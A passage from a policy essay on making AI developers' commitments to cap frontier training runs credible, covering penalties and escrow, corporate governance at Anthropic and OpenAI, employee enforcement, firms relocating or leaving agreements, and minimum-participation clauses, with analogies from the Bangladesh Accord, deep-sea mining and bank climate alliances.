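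Others thought the plan too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They said companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Their objection is hard to answer if capability thresholds are the only limit, but an agency that could also stop any training run above a fixed size would not have to predict what the model could do.

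Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. He noted that the one federal bill the company had backed did none of these things, and suggested writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supported it. That would be a good test and would take little effort. Congress may get a chance to try it, because Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

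Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would require an authority's approval before training and four include kill-switches in the hardware. Both measures prevent the gain from a breach, so they don't depend on setting a large enough fine. But they can only stop runs that the authorities know about, so an agreement would still need penalties for hidden runs.

### Penalties that firms arrange themselves

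A firm that wants to be believed does not have to wait for Congress. Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that companies often support their promises with the equivalent of hostages. For example, a supplier hesitates to build a factory that can serve only one customer, because the customer could then cancel its orders. If the customer hands over something it would forfeit by cancelling, the supplier can safely build.

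The best hostage is valuable to the party that gives it up but not to the party that holds it. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the one his rival would be less tempted to keep. A copy of a developer's model would be a terrible hostage because the holder might value it more than the agreement. Money has a milder version of the same problem, since rivals who would share a forfeited deposit of $20 billion would have a strong reason to accuse the firm falsely. A neutral bank should hold the deposit, arbitrators should decide whether the firm has broken its promise, and any forfeited money should go to someone who has no part in the accusation or the decision.

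A deposit of this kind, called escrow, works well as a penalty because the firm has already handed over the money, but it is expensive for honest firms. If a developer could earn 5 percentage points more by investing the $20 billion in its own business, escrow would add $1 billion a year to K, the cost of joining. The cautious firm in the earlier example gained $1.5 billion in total by joining and complying, so two years of escrow would make it better off staying out.

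A firm could use a performance bond instead of escrow. An insurer or bank agrees to pay if the firm breaks its promise, and then recovers the money from the firm. At a premium of 1%, a $20 billion bond would cost $200 million a year. The insurer would want to inspect the firm before issuing the bond, and outsiders could infer from the premium how risky the insurer thought the promise was. Few insurers could bear a loss of $20 billion, so a group would have to share it, and they might demand collateral that made the bond nearly as expensive as escrow.

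Pledging shares would tie up less cash. A company worth $1 trillion could place 2% of its shares with a trustee, who would return them when the agreement ended or sell them after a breach. A sale would cost existing shareholders $20 billion through dilution. The penalty would also grow if the forbidden run succeeded and raised the share price, though at 2% it would grow far more slowly than the gain.

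The firm could also sign a contract with a liquidated damages clause, which fixes the damages for a breach in advance. Courts in the United States enforce these clauses only if the amount is a reasonable forecast of the other party's loss. English courts are more flexible but still refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The penalty rule divides the firm's gain by q, so it may produce a sum far above any loss the other party can show, which a court could refuse to enforce. The contract should therefore state why the other parties have a large interest in compliance. It might also adopt the law of a country such as Switzerland, where courts enforce contractual penalties but can reduce excessive ones. A statute authorising the penalty would be safer than relying on the contract alone.

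### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Many brands already had codes of conduct for their suppliers and paid auditors to check compliance, but workers had no way to enforce the codes.

Within weeks, two global trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions signed a five-year contract with a group of brands, called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered some 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected each factory, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. The brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs, stop buying from any that refused, and negotiate prices that let suppliers pay for the work. Each brand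 also paid up to $500,000 a year towards inspections.

A union that thought a brand was breaking these terms could complain to a steering committee, which had equal numbers of brand and union members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

In 2016 the two federations used this procedure to bring claims against two brands, whose names remain confidential, for failing to make suppliers meet their deadlines and failing to help them afford the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear both claims, and the brands settled within about four months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories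 and the rest to a union fund for workers. The terms of the other settlement are secret.

Several features made the promise enforceable. The unions had the right to sue and represented people who wanted them to use it. Without the unions, the brands might have quietly forgiven each other's breaches. Public inspection reports gave the unions evidence of missed deadlines, so they didn't have to search the brands' files. The brands also had assets in countries whose courts would enforce an award.

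The Accord's enforceability also kept some companies out. Gap objected to the legal risk and, with Walmart, helped to found a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to sue. Bangladesh's High Court also ordered the Accord to leave the country after a factory owner sued, and in 2020 a new local body that included factory owners took over the inspections. The brands' duties to the unions continued under a successor agreement.

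An AI version would need someone to fill the unions' role. A foundation with its own money might be able to, if it were a party to the contract and could see the evaluators' findings. The penalties would also have to be far larger. A payment of $2.3 million can make a clothing company keep its promise when the repairs cost a similar amount, but it would not deter a developer that could gain billions by breaking the agreement.

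### When a firm cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause will take too little care and carry out too much risky activity, because it ignores any loss beyond its own wealth. If W is the most that the firm can pay, the penalty rule becomes

q × min(L, W) ≥ C

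Suppose a young developer has assets of $5 billion. A $20 billion fine would cost it only $5 billion, so with a 30% chance of having to pay (q = 0.3), the expected penalty would be $1.5 billion, far below a gain of $6 billion. Raising the fine to $100 billion would not increase the expected penalty, because the firm could still pay only $5 billion. A firm close to bankruptcy is even harder to deter, since its owners will lose their investment anyway unless the run saves the company.

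The largest developers could probably pay $20 billion, but much of their value lies in their models, staff and share price, and that value could collapse after a breach. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on a company's data centres would also be paid before an international body.

The most direct response is to require security in advance. A firm that can't post a bond or an escrow deposit would not be permitted to carry out large runs. This would protect the largest companies from competition, as Sacks and Le Pogam fear, but the agreement could reduce the problem by requiring less security from firms with fewer chips. Making the parent company liable also increases W.

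Other sanctions don't depend on a firm's wealth. A manager can't pass a prison sentence on to creditors, and a firm without access to chips can't train its next model. Doubling the detection probability q from 0.3 to 0.6 would also help, because it halves the necessary loss to $10 billion, which more firms could pay. But that is still twice what the young developer owns, so a regulator would also need the power to stop its runs in advance.

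### When the home state protects the firm

Some authority must impose these public penalties, and a firm's home state may prefer not to. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, had paid bribes to win contracts in Saudi Arabia. It dropped the case after the government warned that Saudi Arabia might stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. Britain had joined a convention against foreign bribery, which says that neither national economic interest nor relations with another state may influence such investigations. The House of Lords still held in 2008 that stopping the investigation had been lawful.

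An AI developer could expect at least as much sympathy from a government that thought it was in a race. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of Trump's June order, begins by praising the industry and refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The action against Anthropic that month showed that this sympathy has limits, but its purpose was to keep a model from foreigners. The government might be less willing to punish an American developer at China's request.

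A company's home state can also negotiate a smaller penalty for it. After the American ban brought ZTE close to collapse, Xi asked Trump to help, and the Commerce Department replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine. ZTE also had to place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept outside compliance monitors for ten years. The terms were severe, but ZTE survived because its government had something to offer in return.

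Large companies are usually subject to more than one government, which limits how far their home government can protect them. The US Justice Department pursued BAE after Britain stopped, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements about its compliance programme. It paid a $400 million fine. This is another reason to let courts in every member state enforce penalties against a developer, because its home state could not then end the matter alone.

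Other states also control some of what a developer needs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore withhold new chips even from an American developer, if they were willing to risk a dispute with the United States. The developer would keep the chips it already had, which might be enough to finish the run.

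Having a neutral bank in a third country hold a developer's deposit in advance avoids some of this politics, because nobody has to persuade the home state to collect a fine. The home state could still order the developer not to cooperate with the arbitrators, so refusing to cooperate should itself count as a breach. The government could not easily recover the deposit, but it could compensate the developer from public funds, and it would if it wanted the forbidden model badly enough to spend $20 billion on it.

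## Make the promise survive changes of management and ownership

A firm can avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by changing the promise first. If the board can repeal a compute cap on Tuesday, the firm can start a large run on Wednesday without breaking any promise. New managers or owners may want that repeal more than the people who signed did. The durability of a firm's promise therefore depends on how hard the rules make it to change.

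### What made the English Crown's debts believable

Lending to a seventeenth-century English king was risky because nobody could make him repay. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt, mostly owed to London bankers. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that the revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament gained firm control of taxation and set aside particular taxes to repay particular loans, and kings could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against them. A king who wanted to default now needed the agreement of a body that represented many of his lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

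The main challenge to this history is that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, 2006) found this, and also that the costs moved with wars more than with reforms. *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (David Stasavage, 2003) argues that Parliament's powers reassured lenders mainly when the Whigs, the party closest to the lenders, were in control. If this is right, a veto protects a promise only while the people who hold the veto want the promise kept.

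Companies have something like ratification, but only for some decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a company's certificate of incorporation sets out its basic rules. To amend it, the board must normally propose a change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A safety policy usually sits outside the certificate, so the board can change it without a shareholder vote. To fill Parliament's role in ratification, a body would need a veto over the policy that management could not take away, and members who cared about the policy.

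### Who can undo each safeguard

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status protects directors from the complaint that they sacrificed profits by holding back a training run, but it would also protect directors who went ahead with the run, since they could claim to have struck the balance differently. Unless the company's certificate of incorporation sets a stricter requirement, the board and a bare majority of shareholder votes can drop the status.

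Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It has no power over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive, though a majority of the board could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

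The trust has not always used all its power. In early October, one of the four board seats it fills was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei able to break a tie. The trustees' priorities also matter, as the Whigs' did. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank, the head of a global health organisation and a physicist. Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

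NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, so any one founder could block it. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing. The trust is therefore weakest when all the founders want to go faster.

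OpenAI's non-profit board used a more direct power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to act, but unlike Parliament it didn't control the money.

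When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. It kept about a quarter of the operating company's shares and the right to appoint and remove that company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, and OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

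The attorneys general come closest to playing Parliament's part, because OpenAI can't dismiss them. But they are elected, so their successors may care less about the undertakings. The committee's express power to halt releases may not cover training runs. At first, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, and the undertakings allowed a year to appoint at least two foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

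OpenAI's 2018 charter, most of which Amodei wrote while he worked there, promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified and work out the details case by case. Despite its name, the charter was a policy statement separate from the certificate of incorporation, so shareholders had no vote on changing it.

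| Safeguard | What it protects | Who can remove or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Directors who put safety before profit | By default, the board and a majority of the votes |
| Anthropic's trust | The choice of most directors | All seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders |
| OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee | The choice of directors, and the power to stop a release | The foundation's board, within the limits set by the undertakings |
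| A company policy, such as OpenAI's 2018 charter | The promise itself | The company's own leadership |

The safeguards that are hardest to remove decide who runs the company. None of them prevents those people from changing a safety policy.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be and set security and deployment safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It reserved the right to loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board had to consult the trust before amending the policy, but didn't need its consent.

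In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it judged the risk of catastrophe significant and believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. Without such a lead, it would try to match or exceed their safety efforts. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

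Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that month that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said its capability thresholds had proved hard to test, governments had done less than it hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone.

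Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read an early draft, found the change understandable. But he feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment when someone would raise the alarm. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

This is the time inconsistency problem in practice. In 2023 no model was close to the higher levels, so the promise was easy for Anthropic to keep, and it helped the company recruit staff and reassure officials. By 2026 a pause could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and it withdrew the promise. People who had joined partly because of the pledge couldn't get back the years they had worked there. Anthropic broke no rule, since its board was free to amend the policy, and the trust designed to protect its mission was in place throughout.

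The counter-argument is that a rigid promise made in ignorance can be worse than one the firm can amend. A rule written in 2023 might require expensive safeguards against a minor danger and not cover a serious one. A firm that can't change a bad rule also has a reason to design tests that never trigger it, so outsiders would lose honest information about its models. Anthropic at least made its change openly and gave its reasons.

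In the economist Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government does best with a middle course between rigid rules and none. It lets an independent central banker set policy but keeps the right to overrule the banker at a cost. That cost deters the government from interfering in ordinary times but not in a crisis. Similarly, if amending a compute cap cost a developer $5 billion, the developer would keep a cap that cost it $2 billion but amend one that cost it $15 billion.

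For a developer, though, the size of the loss isn't enough to tell whether the rule is wrong. A sensible cap could cost the firm $15 billion if a rival was about to take its customers, and a badly designed one could cost just as much. Making amendments expensive will deter trivial ones, but somebody without a stake in the race still has to judge the reasons for the others.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

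Ordinary investors gained little formal control when Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and issuing new shares can't dilute those votes. The founders decide by majority how to cast them. If they can't reach a majority, the votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days. Shareholders wouldn't normally vote on a pause, but if the founders couldn't reach a majority because they disagreed about one, investors could decide who filled the three board seats that the trust doesn't control.

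Going public does not change the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit, but it lets more shareholders sue to enforce it. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed one, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) values Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so 2% would have been about $30 billion. A safety foundation could now afford enough shares to sue. However, courts would probably defer to directors who had made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and an investor who thought Anthropic too cautious could sue under the same rule.

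Listing also exposes a company to more liability for false statements. Investors who bought shares in the offering can recover losses from a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must show intent or recklessness. A promise therefore carries more legal risk in the registration statement than in a speech. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to pace the frontier except admit embedded evaluators. Amodei went further in a speech on the day of the listing, saying that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Anthropic did delay a run eleven days later, but a court might dismiss a promise made in a speech as too vague to support a claim.

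The filing does make restraint legally safer. Anthropic told investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders who lost money because of a pause would struggle to argue that the company hadn't warned them.

The pressure to grow comes less from shareholders' votes than from what Anthropic has already agreed to buy. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. They include around $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Spread evenly, those contracts alone would cost $45–64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the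 twelve months to September. Revenue is growing fast enough that Anthropic may easily afford this, but a long pause that slowed its growth would leave it paying for chips it couldn't fully use.

newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic's filing lists competition, senior departures and rapid growth as things that could pull the company away from its mission. Amodei argues that the money from the listing will strengthen the company's resolve. It should help Anthropic survive a pause, adding to the roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments the company already had in June. But a rich company can still want to beat its competitors, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan. A strict limit on training would hold back that work.

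### Employees as enforcers

Frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people, so their staff can sometimes enforce a promise that the board would rather not keep. But staff can also weaken a board that is responsible for keeping a promise. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, they helped defeat the one body with a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission first.

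Other letters have asked for more caution. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public about risks. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, two months before Amodei published an essay with almost the same title. The timing suggests that staff pressure may have influenced him, but he could have reached the same view without it. A letter also has little force unless its signers are prepared to leave.

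A resignation deprives the employer of an expert and attracts attention. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. But each resignation removes someone who might have objected to the next decision. If the most cautious people leave first, those who remain are less likely to resist a breach.

Since Anthropic's listing, employees could lose more money by speaking up. NPR reports that its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, though some will own far more than others. If exposing a forbidden run cut the share price by 20%, an employee with the average holding would lose almost $9 million. Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving employees special shares that let them vote on certain matters but have no financial value. Mowshowitz says those votes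 depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, so the staff with the most influence are often those who have given up the most, though they may still want the share price to rise for their charities' sake.

The law protects some employees who report wrongdoing. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who report a serious risk of catastrophe or a violation of the act, but it covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer who schedules work on the chips might be the first to notice a forbidden run but not be covered. If the firm is publicly listed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Both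 provisions would help if the firm had lied to investors about its training runs.

These laws would not have affected the change to Anthropic's scaling policy, which was public and apparently lawful. They also don't clearly protect someone who reports a breach of a private contract. A training-run agreement should let any employee or contractor report a suspected breach to the international body, and void any contract that punishes them for doing so. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

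### Terms that make the promise harder to change

 Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps it has taken. The strongest way to do so would be to move a promise out of company policy and into the certificate of incorporation, with these conditions for changing it:

- **A supermajority.** If raising the compute cap required 80% of the votes, Anthropic's founders, with 50.1%, would also need about 60% of the public shareholders' votes. This is a weak protection by itself, because investors may be keener than the founders to remove the cap.
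- **Outside consent.** A body that gains nothing from the run should have to agree in writing. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate already protected the trust's special share in this way. As loops explains, converting it into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The same rule could protect a compute cap, with the international body holding a second veto in case the trustees lost interest.
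- **A notice period.** The firm should publish the proposed change and its reasons, then wait twelve months before the change takes effect. A developer that was three months behind a rival could not use the amendment to catch up quickly, and governments would have time to respond.
- **Consent to new owners.** The trust was already entitled to advance notice if a majority of the shares or a sufficiently capable model was about to change hands. The agreement should go further and forbid either transfer until the buyer has accepted the cap.
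- **An emergency procedure.** A panel of outsiders could suspend a rule within two weeks if the firm showed that the rule itself was creating a danger, for example by blocking the training needed to repair an unsafe model. Lost revenue would not count.

The board should be able to tighten the cap on its own, since only loosening it needs these checks. Even if the firm met these conditions, its contract with the international body would still bind it, but the board could order a breach much more easily once it had repealed the internal rules. The contract should therefore treat an unauthorised repeal as a breach, so that governments could act before a forbidden run began.

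## Prepare for firms that leave, relocate or wait for rivals

A firm may be able to escape a training-run agreement without breaking it, either by withdrawing or by having an affiliate outside the agreement do the training. Other firms may never join, including some that would hold back if they could be sure their rivals would too.

### How states leave and how firms leave

States usually have to give notice before they leave a treaty. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice. The delay gives other governments time to bargain, and a state that leaves still has to deal with its neighbours on trade, debt and borders. These restraints may not work. North Korea gave notice under the non-proliferation treaty in 1993 and suspended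 its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it said that only one day of the notice period remained, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

A firm that has only made a pledge can withdraw it at once, without giving notice. Unlike a state, it can also hand the work to an affiliate that has made no pledge. Much of what the affiliate would need is easy to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour. The chips and power supply are much harder to move, so the firm would have to rent or build a large cluster in the new country.

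A home state that wants the agreement kept can make it very difficult for a firm to leave or relocate. The United States can restrict exports of both chips and models, and it used export controls on Anthropic in June. Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use them again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* But a powerful state outside the agreement can help a firm get round it.

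### The Metals Company

The Metals Company owns NORI, the contractor that Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. The two subsidiaries' contracts with the International Seabed Authority do not allow commercial mining, and the Authority's members have argued for years over the rules for it. In March 2025 the company announced that it would seek permits from the United States instead. The US has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 law lets it license its citizens and companies to mine in international waters. In April Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days.

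The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, began to accept combined applications for exploration and mining. The Metals Company filed the first the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area overlaps areas that NORI and TOML hold from the Authority. In April, NOAA found that the application met the statute's requirements. In May it certified another application, to explore a further 122,000 square kilometres, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Despite that title, NOAA had not yet issued a licence. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on the combined application by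 mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The Metals Company did not have to move its headquarters or give up its contracts with the Authority. The Authority responded by asking its legal and technical commission to look into possible breaches by contractors, an inquiry that A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) attributes largely to the company's American applications. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that in June 2026 NORI sued to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, which was due for renewal in July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that NORI's and TOML's cases were the first contentious proceedings to come before the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

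The chamber's judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give both subsidiaries enough information to answer the inquiry, according to The Metals Company's own account, *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). The orders protect the subsidiaries until a final judgment but do not settle whether either broke its contract. Later in July the Authority's council extended the disputed contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

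Going to the US has so far brought the company legal fees, a hostile inquiry and some uncertainty, but it has not lost either of its contracts. Conservation groups have also sued NOAA over its certification of an exploration application. Investors and partners have mostly stayed. Korea Zinc, whose home country belongs to the Authority, invested about $85 million in June 2025. Allseas, the company's main engineering partner, agreed in May 2026 to fund a significant part of the mining system's development, according to The Metals Company's *TMC and Allseas Sign Commercial Agreement* (2026).

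The company may face a larger problem when it tries to sell its metal. The convention forbids anyone to acquire rights to seabed minerals outside its system or to recognise rights acquired that way, so a smelter or buyer in one of its roughly 170 member countries could face a lawsuit. A training-run agreement could copy this rule by forbidding anyone in a member country to sell, host or use a model trained in breach of the cap. The rule might work better for AI, because customers usually know who made the model they are using, whereas refined nickel looks the same wherever it came from.

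A notice period would not have stopped The Metals Company, because it never withdrew. A training-run contract should therefore make it a breach for the parent or any affiliate to apply to another state for permission to exceed the cap. The contract should also specify how breaches will be investigated, so that a firm can't delay the case by disputing the procedure.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

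Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with the finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets within 18 months, but they could leave at any time. At its height, the alliance had more than 140 members, with about two-fifths of the world's banking assets.

American banks faced political pressure over their membership well before they left. In October 2022, the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from the six largest about their part in the alliance. Texas had already restricted public contracts with financial companies it judged to be boycotting oil and gas, and Republicans in Congress later accused climate coalitions of running a "climate cartel". Goldman Sachs withdrew on 6 December 2024, a month after Trump's election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup,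 Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase followed by 7 January 2025.

The biggest Canadian banks left later that month, and several large Japanese banks left in March. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to end it as a membership body and that it was ceasing operations immediately. Its guidance on setting targets remains public.

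The banks faced no penalty for leaving, and some benefited. Texas's attorney general had been reviewing several of them, which threatened their business with the state, and closed those reviews after they left. Most of the banks said they would keep their own climate targets, which spared them some criticism, but Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for financed emissions ten weeks after leaving.

Leaving may have been easy because membership had never required much. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in 19 European countries. Large banks and those that already lent most to polluting industries were the most likely to make climate commitments, and their environmental ratings rose when they did. Banks with commitments reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, but so did banks without them, and the data ruled out an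 additional cut of more than 2.6%. The committed banks' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions.

Banks' narrower promises to limit coal financing may have done more. The economists Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks adopted policies against financing coal, coal companies borrowed less and their power plants were more likely to close. A compute cap is more like a coal policy than a net-zero goal, because anyone with the data can tell whether a firm has kept to the cap.

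In the terms used for AI firms, C was close to zero for most of the banks, so they probably didn't leave because C rose. K rose instead, when American politicians made membership burdensome. The same could happen to a developer that joined an international agreement its own government disliked. Penalties for breach would not prevent this, because a firm can leave without breaching. The agreement could require a deposit that a firm forfeits if it leaves before an agreed date, but a home government determined to force the firm out could still impose a larger loss.

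### Why a firm that wants restraint may not join

Some developers say they would like everyone to slow down but won't do so alone. This can be a sincere position. Suppose a firm's payoffs depend on whether its rivals hold back, with invented figures in billions of dollars:

| | All its rivals hold back | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 2 | −3 |
| The firm races | 1 | 0 |

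This firm prefers joint restraint to everything else, including racing while the others hold back, perhaps because its managers think any race is dangerous. But if it holds back and a rival doesn't, it loses 3. Let p be the probability it gives to all its rivals holding back. Holding back is worth 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, and racing is worth p. The firm therefore holds back only if

5p − 3 ≥ p, so p ≥ 0.75

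Suppose a firm will hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that all its rivals will too. With one rival, it needs to be 75% sure of that firm. With four rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 93% sure of each, because 0.93 to the fourth power is about 0.75. Firms that all want restraint can easily end up racing because none is sure enough that the others will hold back.

Developers describe their situation this way. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development in September, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to start without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their endorsement was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop" (Berkowitz,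 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But a firm with the payoffs in the table would also refuse to go first if it doubted that its rivals would follow, and a firm that wanted only to win would give the same reasons for refusing.

### What a minimum-participation clause can and cannot do

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement binds nobody until a stated set of actors has joined, so a firm can sign without risking the −3. If a rival refuses to sign, the firm can still race and gets 0, as it would have anyway. If everyone signs, the cap takes effect, and each firm gets more by holding back with the others (2) than by racing (1).

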